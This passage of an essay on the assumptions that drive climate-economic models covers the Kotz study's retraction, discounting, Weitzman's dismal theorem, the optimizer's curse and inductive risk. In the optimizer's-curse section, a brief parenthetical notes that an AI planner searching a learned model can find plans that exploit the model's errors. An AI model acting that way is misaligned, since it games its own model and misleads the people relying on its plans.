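Howard and Sterner (2025), in *Methodology Matters*, tried to deal with both problems. They removed duplicates, which left 105 estimates from 38 studies, and fitted a formula with a separate term for each kind of harm. The loss, as a percentage of output at T degrees, is 0.622 × T^1.5, plus 1.775 × T^1.5 if catastrophes count, plus 1.997 × T if effects on growth count. At 3°C this gives:

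| Harm included | Loss of output at 3°C |
|---|---|
| Neither growth effects nor catastrophes | 3.2% |
| Growth effects | 9.2% |
| Catastrophes | 12.5% |
| Both | 18.5% |

The highest figure is almost six times the lowest, although all four come from the same data and formula. The larger ones are also poorly measured. The standard error of the catastrophe coefficient is 1.858, slightly more than the coefficient itself, so the data are consistent with a true value of zero. Howard and Sterner weight each kind of harm by the probability that it belongs in the total, about 60 percent in both cases. Their best estimate is 7.1 to 12.6 percent, depending on how narrowly they define a catastrophe.

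Barrage and Nordhaus got only 1.6 percent from published studies for DICE-2023, before they added tipping points and a margin for omissions. Howard and Sterner trace the disagreement mainly to which studies each team searched for and kept, how it weighted them, and whether it corrected for differences in method. Pooling studies averages out some of their individual errors, but it also introduces new choices, which in this case at least double the result.

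### Does warming lower output or slow its growth?

The growth term in that formula is a structural assumption. Suppose a hot year lowers a country's output by 1 percent. If the country recovers the loss the following year, output returns to its old path. If growth only returns to its normal rate, output stays 1 percent below the old path permanently. The two cases look identical in the data at the end of the hot year.

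They have very different consequences once the heat is permanent. In the first case output stays about 1 percent lower. In the second, each year adds a further loss to all the earlier ones. For an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, the shortfall in output develops as follows:

| Years of warming | Output 2% lower every year | Growth of 1.9% a year | Growth of 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
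| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 2% | 9% | 39% |

A loss of a tenth of a percentage point in annual growth is very hard to detect in national statistics, which often move by more than a point from one year to the next. Yet after a century it costs more than four times as much as the 2 percent loss that looked much worse at the start. Researchers look for lasting effects by checking whether growth rebounds after a hot year. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* reports suggestive but statistically ambiguous evidence of permanent effects.

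Growth damage can also produce absurd results when modellers project it far ahead. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses six damage functions, four that lower the level of output and two that change its growth. The growth functions needed artificial limits to stop warming from destroying more than 100 percent of the output expected without it, or adding more than 500 percent, in any country and year. Gains are possible because productivity in one of the functions peaks at around 13°C, so colder countries benefit from some warming. No one has observed warmer weather raising output by several hundred percent, and the limit itself is a modelling choice.

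Earlier studies found that the social cost of carbon is much higher if warming damages growth rather than production, by a factor of 2.7 in Dietz and Stern's model and 6.7 in one by Moore and Diaz. Guivarch and Pottier (2017), in *Climate Damage on Production or on Growth*, object that these comparisons change both the form of the damage and its total size. They held the total fixed, measuring it as the welfare lost under unabated warming compared with an economy without climate damage. Which form then gives the higher social cost of carbon depends mainly on pure time preference and the elasticity of marginal utility. Whether this factual assumption raises or lowers the carbon price can therefore depend on ethical assumptions.

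The choice of form still matters. Guivarch and Pottier could fix the total because they were experimenting on a model. Someone who fits the two forms to the same few decades of weather can't fix it, and can get very different totals for 2100.

### The Kotz study

In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change" by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used data on regions within countries, about 20 per country on average, and included rainfall and daily variability as well as average temperature. They estimated how long the effect on growth lasts, with lags of up to ten years, instead of assuming it is either momentary or permanent. They projected that incomes would be 19 percent lower by mid-century than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. The projected loss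 for 2100 would be 62 percent with high emissions. Critics later noted that this was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to judge their climate risks. In November 2024, it adopted the Kotz damage function for its long-term scenarios (NGFS, 2024). The Dutch bank ABN AMRO estimates in *New NGFS scenarios* that losses from physical climate damage became two to four times as large as in the previous round.

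Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang of Stanford then reran the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. The Daily Herald reported that nearly every omission made little difference. But without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 62 to 23 percent in 2100 and from 19 to 6 percent in 2050, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

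In the study's data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90 percent in 2000. World Bank figures show no such fall, as the news agency Fergana pointed out. They put the country's annual growth over four decades between −0.2 and 7.7 percent. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that reflect what money buys locally. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so joining the two series created a false drop. The regression then attributed part of this drop to the weather.

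A second criticism was that, even without the error, the data held less information than Kotz and his co-authors had assumed. They had treated different regions as independent, but splitting a country into 20 regions doesn't give 20 times as much information if the regions rise and fall together. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country, after allowing for the variables in the model. As a rough guide, 20 regions with that correlation provide about as much information about their country's average as one and a half independent regions would. In the original study, the high- and low-emission futures became distinguishable in 2049. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, the uncertainty grew so much that they were indistinguishable until after 2100. His corrected tests also favoured a model with no climate variables.

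That last result means that these data can't establish how much economic harm climate change does, not that it does none. An uncertainty range that includes zero can also include very large losses.

### The revision and the retraction

The PIK team accepted both criticisms in substance and published a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a control for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The estimated mid-century loss fell only from 18.8 to 17.4 percent, or from $38 trillion to $32 trillion a year, but its likely range widened from 11–29 to 6–31 percent. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the loss at about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times in the original. *Nature* considered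 the changes too large for a correction, and the team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025.

Kotz and colleagues maintain that their qualitative conclusions stand. In a statement to Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) listed three: climate change substantially harms the economy, the harm outweighs the cost of ambitious mitigation, and poor countries that contributed least to the problem suffer most. Some outside evidence supports them. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports projections from other data, without the Uzbek error, that agree with the Kotz results in sign and order of magnitude. But 6 percent and 19 percent are of the same order of magnitude, so this agreement doesn't show which is nearer the truth.

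Deleting Uzbekistan cut the original estimate to 6 percent, while correcting its data left 17 percent. This is odd, because one small country with ordinary data should have little influence either way. The other changes, such as the new trend control, probably pushed the estimate back up. They may well be improvements, but then the 17 percent depends on choices made after the critique, and its closeness to the original 19 percent is weaker confirmation than it looks. PIK adds that the revised estimate stays within the main uncertainty range when Uzbekistan is left out, but this is a lenient test because the range starts at 6 percent.

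The comparison with mitigation costs also counts losses that mitigation can't prevent. PIK describes the mid-century losses as "committed" because past emissions cause them. Even the 6 percent figure would leave the damage at nearly twice the cost of mitigation, if the dollar amounts shrink in proportion, but that ratio doesn't measure how much damage a policy would avoid. A government needs to know this to judge the policy, and it depends on how far the high- and low-emission futures diverge later in the century. Schötz could not detect that difference before 2100.

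Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argues that once the Uzbek data are corrected, the projected damage is not statistically different from zero at any point this century. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, also considers the high-emission scenario behind the 2100 figures implausible. In a critique for the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association of American banks, Hopper contends that adding up lagged effects over many years, without making them fade, probably exaggerates the damage. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his point either.

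Schötz seems to be right about the correlations. The authors chose the 500 km limit because correlation fades with distance, but in his figures it fades mainly at borders. Regions of the same country have an average correlation of 0.65 when they are less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 when they are farther apart. For regions of different countries, the averages are 0.17 and −0.02. A limit based on distance therefore misses much of the correlation inside large countries. However, the authors also published uncertainty ranges that have no such limit and group regions by country, as he had suggested.

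The central banks had posted a warning on their website in August 2025. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to consider the retraction when interpreting the long-term scenarios. It also listed the results that don't use the Kotz function, including the short-term scenarios and almost all the figures on the transition to clean energy. It promised a new method in the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and a new independent scientific committee to advise on them. The researchers say they will resubmit. They have filed a newer version of their correction, but no peer-reviewed replacement seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

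By then Howard and Sterner had included the study's original numbers in their meta-analysis. In January 2026 they presented a version that replaced those numbers with the results of Bearpark and his colleagues. The coefficient on growth effects fell from 1.997 to 1.045, less than its standard error. At 3°C, this lowers the estimated loss with growth effects but without catastrophes from 9.2 to about 6.3 percent. The estimate without growth effects hardly changed.

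### Errors and disagreements

Careful checking can correct a mistake such as the Uzbek currency conversion, because there is a right answer that both sides accept once they see it. Checking should eventually settle how strongly regions are correlated too, since anyone with the data can measure that. It cannot settle whether economies will adapt to a climate that none of them has experienced, because the evidence economists would need doesn't exist yet.

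Some removable errors understate the damage. Projections often assume that warming is the same all year round. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper updated in November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner find that allowing for seasonal differences in warming raises the estimated mid-century damage to growth by about 16 percent, largely because summers in the northern mid-latitudes warm faster than the yearly average. Using monthly averages instead of yearly ones removes the error.

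The climate module contains examples of both kinds of problem. Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022) tested the module of DICE-2016 against the large models that climate scientists use in *The climate in climate economics*. They checked its carbon cycle by adding 100 billion tons of carbon to the air and tracking how much stayed there, and its temperature equations by suddenly quadrupling carbon dioxide. The carbon cycle left too much carbon dioxide in the air, and the temperature responded too slowly. With no strong climate policy, these errors partly cancelled out, so the projected warming looked reasonable and a check of that forecast alone would have missed them. Under the model's own best policy, the errors did not cancel out, and the projected warming fell outside the range of the scientific models.

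Folini and colleagues corrected the equations to match the average of the scientific models. The social cost of carbon stayed about the same but became much less sensitive to the discount rate, and projected long-term warming fell by about a degree. So some of the influence that ethical assumptions about discounting had in DICE-2016 came from a mistake in its physics.

But the scientific models also disagree with one another. Folini and colleagues combined three versions of the carbon cycle with three of the temperature response to make nine climate modules, all consistent with the science. With a standard damage function, where the loss rises with the square of the warming, switching between modules changes the social cost of carbon by up to a factor of four, even with emissions and discounting held fixed. Checking won't remove this range, because it reflects what climate scientists don't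 yet know.

Such disagreements carry over into every new question that economists use these models to study. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE-2023 and considers two futures. In the first, AI raises growth modestly, as earlier information technology did, and in the second it has the effect of a new industrial revolution. If climate policy stays weak, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the first future and 0.8°C in the second. The resulting climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic benefits in the first future and about a quarter in the second.

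In the modest future, whether climate policy should become looser or stricter depends on one assumption about AI. Ye and colleagues assume that AI helps societies adapt, and could eventually reduce the loss at 3°C of warming from 3.12 to 1.81 percent of output. Under that assumption, the best policy cuts emissions less than DICE does without AI, but it would cut them more than DICE does if AI didn't help societies adapt.

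They also varied the damage parameter, the discount rate and three assumptions about AI's emissions and its help with adaptation. Of these, the damage parameter had the largest effect on every outcome they examined. Its standard value comes from DICE-2023 and rests partly on Barrage and Nordhaus's judgment.

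## Why do a few assumptions outweigh the rest?

Results like those of Ye and colleagues, in which a few assumptions dominate, are common. An integrated assessment model has dozens of inputs, and most of them could be noticeably wrong without changing which policy comes out best. The few that can change it matter mostly because of where they enter the calculation. The reasons apply beyond climate, although long time horizons strengthen several of them.

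### Small differences in yearly rates

A quantity that grows at a rate r for T years increases by a factor of e^(rT). Raising the rate by one percentage point increases the result by a further factor, which depends only on the number of years:

| Years | Effect of one extra percentage point |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times |
| 50 | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times |
| 200 | 7.4 times |

The cost of a sea wall enters a calculation only once, so a 10 percent overestimate stays at 10 percent whether the wall is built now or in 2100. A discount rate applies to every year, so an error in it compounds. If an analyst sets the rate 10 percent too high, at 3.3 percent instead of 3 percent, harm a century away loses 26 percent of its present value, and harm two centuries away loses 45 percent.

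So inputs that compound are the first to examine. In DICE these include productivity and population growth, the discount rate, and how fast clean technology gets cheaper. Raising an input to a power has a similar but weaker effect. If damage rises with the square of warming, 10 percent more warming means 21 percent more damage.

Even the length of a model's time steps, which few readers would suspect, can change its results. Early versions of DICE advanced in ten-year steps. Cai reports that this raised the optimal carbon tax by up to about 50 percent compared with one-year steps.

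### Values decide which facts matter

Compounding rates can also cancel out. A loss that is a fixed share of consumption grows by g a year, while the Ramsey rule discounts it by δ + ηg, so its present value falls by

δ + (η − 1)g

for each year that the loss lies in the future. When η is 1, growth drops out, and two advisers who agree about everything except growth will value the loss equally. When η is 2, faster growth makes the loss count for less, and when η is 0.5, it makes the loss count for more. An ethical choice therefore determines whether the growth forecast matters, and in which direction.

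The rate of pure time preference also affects how much facts about the distant future matter. In his reply to the *Stern Review*, Nordhaus imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce output by 0.01 percent, starting in 2200 and continuing forever. Under the Review's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Nordhaus called this completely absurd.

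A simple calculation shows where such a large figure comes from. Set η at 1, so that growth drops out, and keep population constant. The weight on each future year then depends only on δ, and the share of all the weight that falls in the distant future is:

| δ | After 2200 | After 2400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 67% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.0007% |

At 0.1 percent, all the years together have as much weight as 1,000 years at today's weight. About 820 of those lie after 2200, and 0.01 percent of 820 years' consumption is about 8 percent of one year's. (Nordhaus's 15 percent comes from the Review's own model, which is less simple.)

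Nordhaus then supposed that the wrinkle had only a 10 percent chance of existing. With conventional discounting, removing the risk would be worth 0.0002 percent of income. With the Review's discounting, it would be worth almost 2 percent, or $1 trillion, and nearly as much if the loss began in 2400. Each percentage point of probability would then be worth about $100 billion, but nobody can estimate the chance of an event in 2200 that precisely. Nordhaus worried that the same reasoning could justify preventive wars over weapons that might spread a century from now.

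The example is less damaging to Stern's ethics than Nordhaus suggests. If all generations count almost equally, a small loss repeated for many centuries adds up to a large one, so paying a lot to prevent it isn't obviously absurd. High discounting also has strange implications. At 3 percent, the same simple calculation treats losing a tenth of all output from 2200 onwards as no worse than losing 1 percent of one year's consumption today. But Nordhaus is right that a low rate makes the result depend on guesswork about the distant future. A higher rate avoids this by giving almost no weight to any facts about that future, even those that scientists manage to establish.

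### Catastrophes

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than the discount rate. He thought the debate about discounting had distracted economists from this problem.

His argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, probability falls so fast as outcomes get more extreme that an analyst can safely ignore the most extreme ones. In a fat-tailed distribution, probability falls more slowly than exponentially.

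Weitzman showed that fat tails can result from ignorance alone. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution. If economists knew its standard deviation, the tails would be thin. But they have to estimate it from limited data, so they must allow for a true standard deviation larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible standard deviations turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but they remain fat with any finite number of observations.

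This matters because an extra pound is worth far more to people who have lost almost everything. With η at 2, it is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. In the following illustration, each row doubles the fall in the logarithm of consumption and divides the probability by 16, as a fat tail might:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra pound (today = 1) | Probability × value |
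|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 16,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 100 million | about 390 |
| 1/100,000,000 | 1 in 4.1 million | 10 million billion | about 2.4 billion |

The last column keeps growing because the value of a pound rises faster than the probability falls. Under a normal distribution centred on today's consumption, with the same probability in the first row, the second row would have a probability of about 3 in 10 billion and would add almost nothing.

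In the general result, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", there is no upper limit on how much society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. The theorem applies when the spread of outcomes is unknown, prior beliefs don't rule out large spreads too firmly, the data are finite, relative risk aversion never falls to zero, and nothing known in advance limits the damage.

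An infinite answer is useless as advice, since it would justify giving up everything. Weitzman therefore set a floor below which consumption cannot fall, and tied it to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of dying. If society values its survival at 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. With η at 2, a pound at that floor is worth 10,000 times as much as a pound today. If society values its survival at 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1 percent, and a pound there is worth a million times as much as a pound today. Nobody knows how to measure the value of civilisation, yet a tenfold difference in the estimate changes the value of a pound at the floor a hundredfold.

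Weitzman applied this to climate change with figures he called "unbelievably crude". He averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity and added a rough allowance for greenhouse gases released by thawing soils. This gave a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. These figures look less secure now, because the likely range for climate sensitivity, 2 to 4.5°C when he wrote, has since narrowed. But the theorem doesn't depend on them, and Weitzman also argued that economists know so little about the damage from extreme warming that even a firm limit on temperature would not solve the problem.

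In reply, Nordhaus (2009) agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the choice of distribution is important, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. The economist Robert Pindyck objected that it makes little sense for the value of an extra pound to rise without limit. If there is a limit, the expected value is finite even when the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify spending more than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) said in the same symposium as both critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

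Pindyck seems right about the infinity. But Weitzman had anticipated the objection in 2009, pointing out that any limit makes the answer finite but the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit. Unless there is an independent reason for a particular limit, it becomes a deciding assumption. Often there is such a reason. A flood, for example, can't destroy more than the property and people in its path, and Weitzman accepted that the theorem has little force when a risk affects only a small part of what a society owns. The theorem is strongest where the worst outcome is the loss of everything, which is also where it gives an adviser the least guidance.

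A standard uncertainty analysis can also miss fat tails. Economists often run a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and average the results. Weitzman observed that no existing climate model tested a 99 percent loss of consumption. If the rarest outcomes contribute most to the average, a simulation that never reaches them will give a stable but wrong answer.

### What a model leaves out

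Leaving a factor out of a model usually has the same effect as setting it to zero, and an analyst can vary every number in the model without testing that assumption.

Standard DICE has no random events. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek added five climate tipping points, changes that become irreversible once they begin: a shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to a more persistent El Niño. Together they raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. By contrast, Nordhaus found that modelling the loss of the Greenland ice sheet made only a small difference. Cai considers the two results consistent if tipping points don't affect one another. Much of what standard DICE leaves out may therefore be the risk that one tipping point will trigger the next,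 which a modeller could miss even after adding each one separately.

The effects of omissions don't always add up, either. In another extension of DICE, uncertainty about long-run growth and the risk of a tipping point each raised the social cost of carbon, but including both raised it no further than including one. So it isn't safe to correct a model's result by estimating the effect of each omission separately and adding the total.

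Omissions can bias an estimate of harm in either direction, because modellers may leave out ways of adapting and future technologies as well as damages. Most climate economists think that, on balance, omissions lead to underestimates. For *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts, who thought the published estimates were too low because they covered too few model structures, omitted some damages and used high discount rates. Moore and colleagues then reweighted 1,823 estimates from 147 studies to correct partly for these problems. This more than doubled the mean, to $283 per ton of carbon dioxide, with a range from $32 to $874. The rise doesn't reflect omissions alone, because the reweighting also changed the discount rates to match the experts' views.

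These omissions limit what anyone can learn by comparing models. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) examined uncertainty about population, productivity and climate sensitivity in several models widely used in climate policy. It found that uncertainty about these parameters mattered more than the differences between the models.

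This is useful evidence against spending all one's effort on choosing the right model. It also fits the way growth compounds, since small differences in population or productivity growth become large over a century. But the comparison only measures the effect of structural assumptions on which the models differ. If every model assumed that warming lowers output without slowing growth, that assumption would not add to the differences between them, however doubtful it was. Dietz and Stern's experiment with DICE showed how much that assumption can matter. The experts' complaint that the literature covers too few model structures points to the same weakness. The finding by Gillingham and colleagues is therefore best read as comparing the effects of three uncertain parameters with the differences among the models that happened to exist.

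### Picking the highest estimate

When a consequentialist decision system chooses the option with the highest estimated value, the choice itself introduces a bias. Suppose ten projects are each truly worth £100 million, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of £30 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about £146 million, so the chosen project will on average be worth about £46 million less than its estimate.

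James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. According to figures reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the winner among equally good options with errors of this kind is overestimated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations when there are 2 options and 1.54 when there are 10. With 100 options, the average is 2.51.

Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate is zero on average, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best doesn't depend on them. A's average overestimate is therefore zero or more.

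The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the average overestimate at 0.54 standard deviations, replacing a figure of 0.22 that resulted from a simulation error. In this example, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because a mistake that raises every estimate equally gives no option an advantage.

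The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an inflated estimate needn't mean a bad choice. He says the problem is the naive estimate of how good the result will be. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate may still be the best bet. But an inflated estimate can cause harm when someone has to decide whether to act at all. A project that costs £120 million looks worthwhile if its benefits are estimated at £146 million, but it isn't if they are really worth £100 million.

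When some estimates are more uncertain than others, the ranking itself becomes unreliable. The blogger titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice between 30 charity projects, half of them well studied and half speculative. The true effects varied equally in both groups, but the errors for the speculative projects were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate led to a speculative project 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly. Considering only the well-studied projects saved almost twice as many lives. The assumptions with the weakest evidence had the most influence on the choice, because they had the most room to be wrong in a project's favour. (A similar problem arises when an AI planner searches for the best plan in a learned model and finds one that exploits the model's errors.)

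Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, an estimate of how good such options usually are. With normal distributions, the formula is:

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1/(1 + (σ_V/σ_μ)²)

Here σ_V is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_μ is the standard deviation of the options' true values. In titotal's simulation, the true values have a standard deviation of 100 lives and the prior mean is zero. For well-studied projects, the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8. For speculative projects, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so α is 0.2. The correction therefore reduces an estimate of 250 lives to 200 for a well-studied project and 50 for a speculative one. With this correction, the simulation chose a well-studied project about 90 percent of the time and made the right choice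 between the two groups about 75 percent of the time.

The correction works in the simulation because titotal knows the true spread. In practice nobody knows it, and Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a 2025 paper on the same problem, warns that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection.

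For example, suppose a well-studied project has an estimate of 200 lives and a speculative one has an estimate of 500. With titotal's numbers, the revised estimates are 160 and 100, so the well-studied project ranks higher. But the true effects of speculative projects could plausibly have a standard deviation of 200 instead of 100, if a few of them are spectacular successes. Their α would then rise to 0.5 and the revised estimate to 250, so the speculative project would rank higher. The ranking changes at a standard deviation of about 137. The correction therefore adds another assumption that can decide the result. It is still worth making, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that the estimates contain no error, or that true values could be almost anything.

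### Worms and dangerous AI

These problems might be unusually severe for climate change, which combines long horizons, possible catastrophes and badly measured damage, but two other cases suggest that much simpler models have them too.

In the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the value of treating children for parasitic worms, the main expected benefit is higher income later in life. The evidence for this benefit comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13 to allow for the chance that it wouldn't be replicated. This one judgment reduces the estimated benefit almost eightfold, about the same factor by which the five tipping points raised the social cost of carbon.

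GiveWell's estimate also left out any decay over time in the income gain from childhood treatment. Suppose that a gain lasts for 40 years and the discount rate is 4 percent. If the gain shrinks by 5 percent a year, its present value is 46 percent lower than if it stays constant, and if it shrinks by 10 percent a year, 64 percent lower. Leaving out the decay rate has the same effect as setting it to zero, and the resulting error compounds each year, so it can be large even within one working life.

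The other case is the economist Charles Jones's model of whether to use AI, given the growth it could bring and the risk that it causes human extinction. In a simple version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

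Another year of AI is worth the risk if it raises the utility of being alive by more than 1 percent. With growth of 10 percent, this holds until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How long that takes depends on η:

| η | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
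| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Climate economists commonly use values of η between 1 and 2. Here, a value of 1 leads to accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, while a value of 2 leads to stopping in less than five years. When η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so there is always something substantial to gain. When η is 2, utility approaches a ceiling, so people who are already fairly rich have little reason to risk their lives for more.

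η also determines how much the growth forecast matters. If AI raised consumption by 20 percent a year instead of 10, someone with η at 1 would use it for 70 years and accept a 50 percent risk of extinction. Someone with η at 2 would use it for 5.5 years and accept a 5 percent risk. A dispute about how fast AI will make people richer is therefore crucial for the first person and almost irrelevant for the second.

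The simple version also counts only consumption. If AI cured diseases too, people would live longer, and extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer the way extra consumption does. Someone with η at 2 might then accept a much larger risk, so a model without medical progress could make that person look more cautious than they are.

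## Can factual assumptions be separated from value judgments?

Whether AI will cure diseases is a factual question. An economist's decision to leave medical progress out of a model of AI is harder to classify, because whether the omission is acceptable depends partly on how much harm it could do. Philosophers of science have argued about such choices since the 1950s. If these choices involve moral judgment, an input that everyone calls empirical may still reflect someone's values.

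### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumes that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argues that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of poison should demand much stronger evidence than someone testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

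It is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis would do harm A and wrongly rejecting it would do harm R. If the hypothesis has probability p, accepting it does less expected harm when (1 − p)A is smaller than pR, which means when

p > A / (A + R)

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, any probability above 50 percent is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 99 percent. Two scientists can therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to accept the hypothesis.

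In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extends Rudner's argument about the final verdict on a hypothesis to the choice of methods, the description of data and the interpretation of results. Her examples are experiments on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals that receive no dioxin also get cancer, so the researchers need a threshold of statistical significance to decide when the difference between the groups counts as an effect. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors at once.

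Douglas gives values an indirect role, which is to help decide how much evidence to demand. She doesn't let them replace evidence, because wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. For example, a doctor who wants to inoculate children with a batch of polio vaccine needs to be surer that it contains no live virus than a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys, so no single verdict suits both. If the scientist reports only the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

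Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view. Jeffrey may have conceded too much, because a forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain is expressing a degree of confidence and doesn't first have to accept a further claim about it. She does have to decide when to stop collecting data, though, and extra checking is more worthwhile when mistakes would do more harm.

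Douglas's objection is more practical. Scientists choose methods and classify data before anyone calculates a probability, and the people who use the result may never hear about those choices. If they don't, they can't apply their own values to the risks those choices involve.

The philosopher Gregor Betz proposes that scientists hedge instead, by stating the limits of their knowledge openly and weakening their claims until the claims are no longer controversial. *Inductive Risk* lists a related reply, that scientists can accept a hypothesis with qualifications, such as making it conditional. This suits IAMs well. "With this damage function and this discount rate, the best carbon price is $50" can be true even if the damage function is wrong. But a government that wants to set a carbon tax eventually has to act on some set of assumptions. Hedging leaves that choice to the government, which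 is arguably where it belongs, but doesn't help the government make it.

### Choosing the shape of a damage function

A damage function is a hard test for both replies, because an economist must choose its form before she can assign a probability to any particular loss. Suppose she considers two curves. In curve A, the share of output that survives warming of T degrees is 1/(1 + 0.0027T²), which is close to standard DICE. Curve B adds 0.0000032T⁷ to the denominator, so output halves at 6°C, as in Weitzman's function.

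| Warming | Loss with curve A | Loss with curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.60% | 0.61% |
| 3°C | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 4°C | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| 6°C | 8.9% | 50% |

At 1.5°C, close to the warming the world has already reached, the curves differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point of output, which is too small for any economic statistics to detect. Under Bayes' rule, the economist updates her odds between the curves by multiplying them by the ratio of how well each curve predicted the data. Here that ratio is almost exactly 1, so her odds barely change. Her expected loss at 6°C is 13 percent if she started with a 10 percent chance of curve B, and 29 percent if she started with a 50 percent chance.

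So the economist can report a probability, as Jeffrey wanted, but she can't get it from the data. Jeffrey noticed a version of this problem himself. He points out in a footnote that Rudolf Carnap still described the choice of formula as a practical decision, even though Carnap treated the link between evidence and probability as a matter of logic. The economist could hedge by reporting a loss of 9 to 50 percent at 6°C, but that range covers only the curves somebody thought to include.

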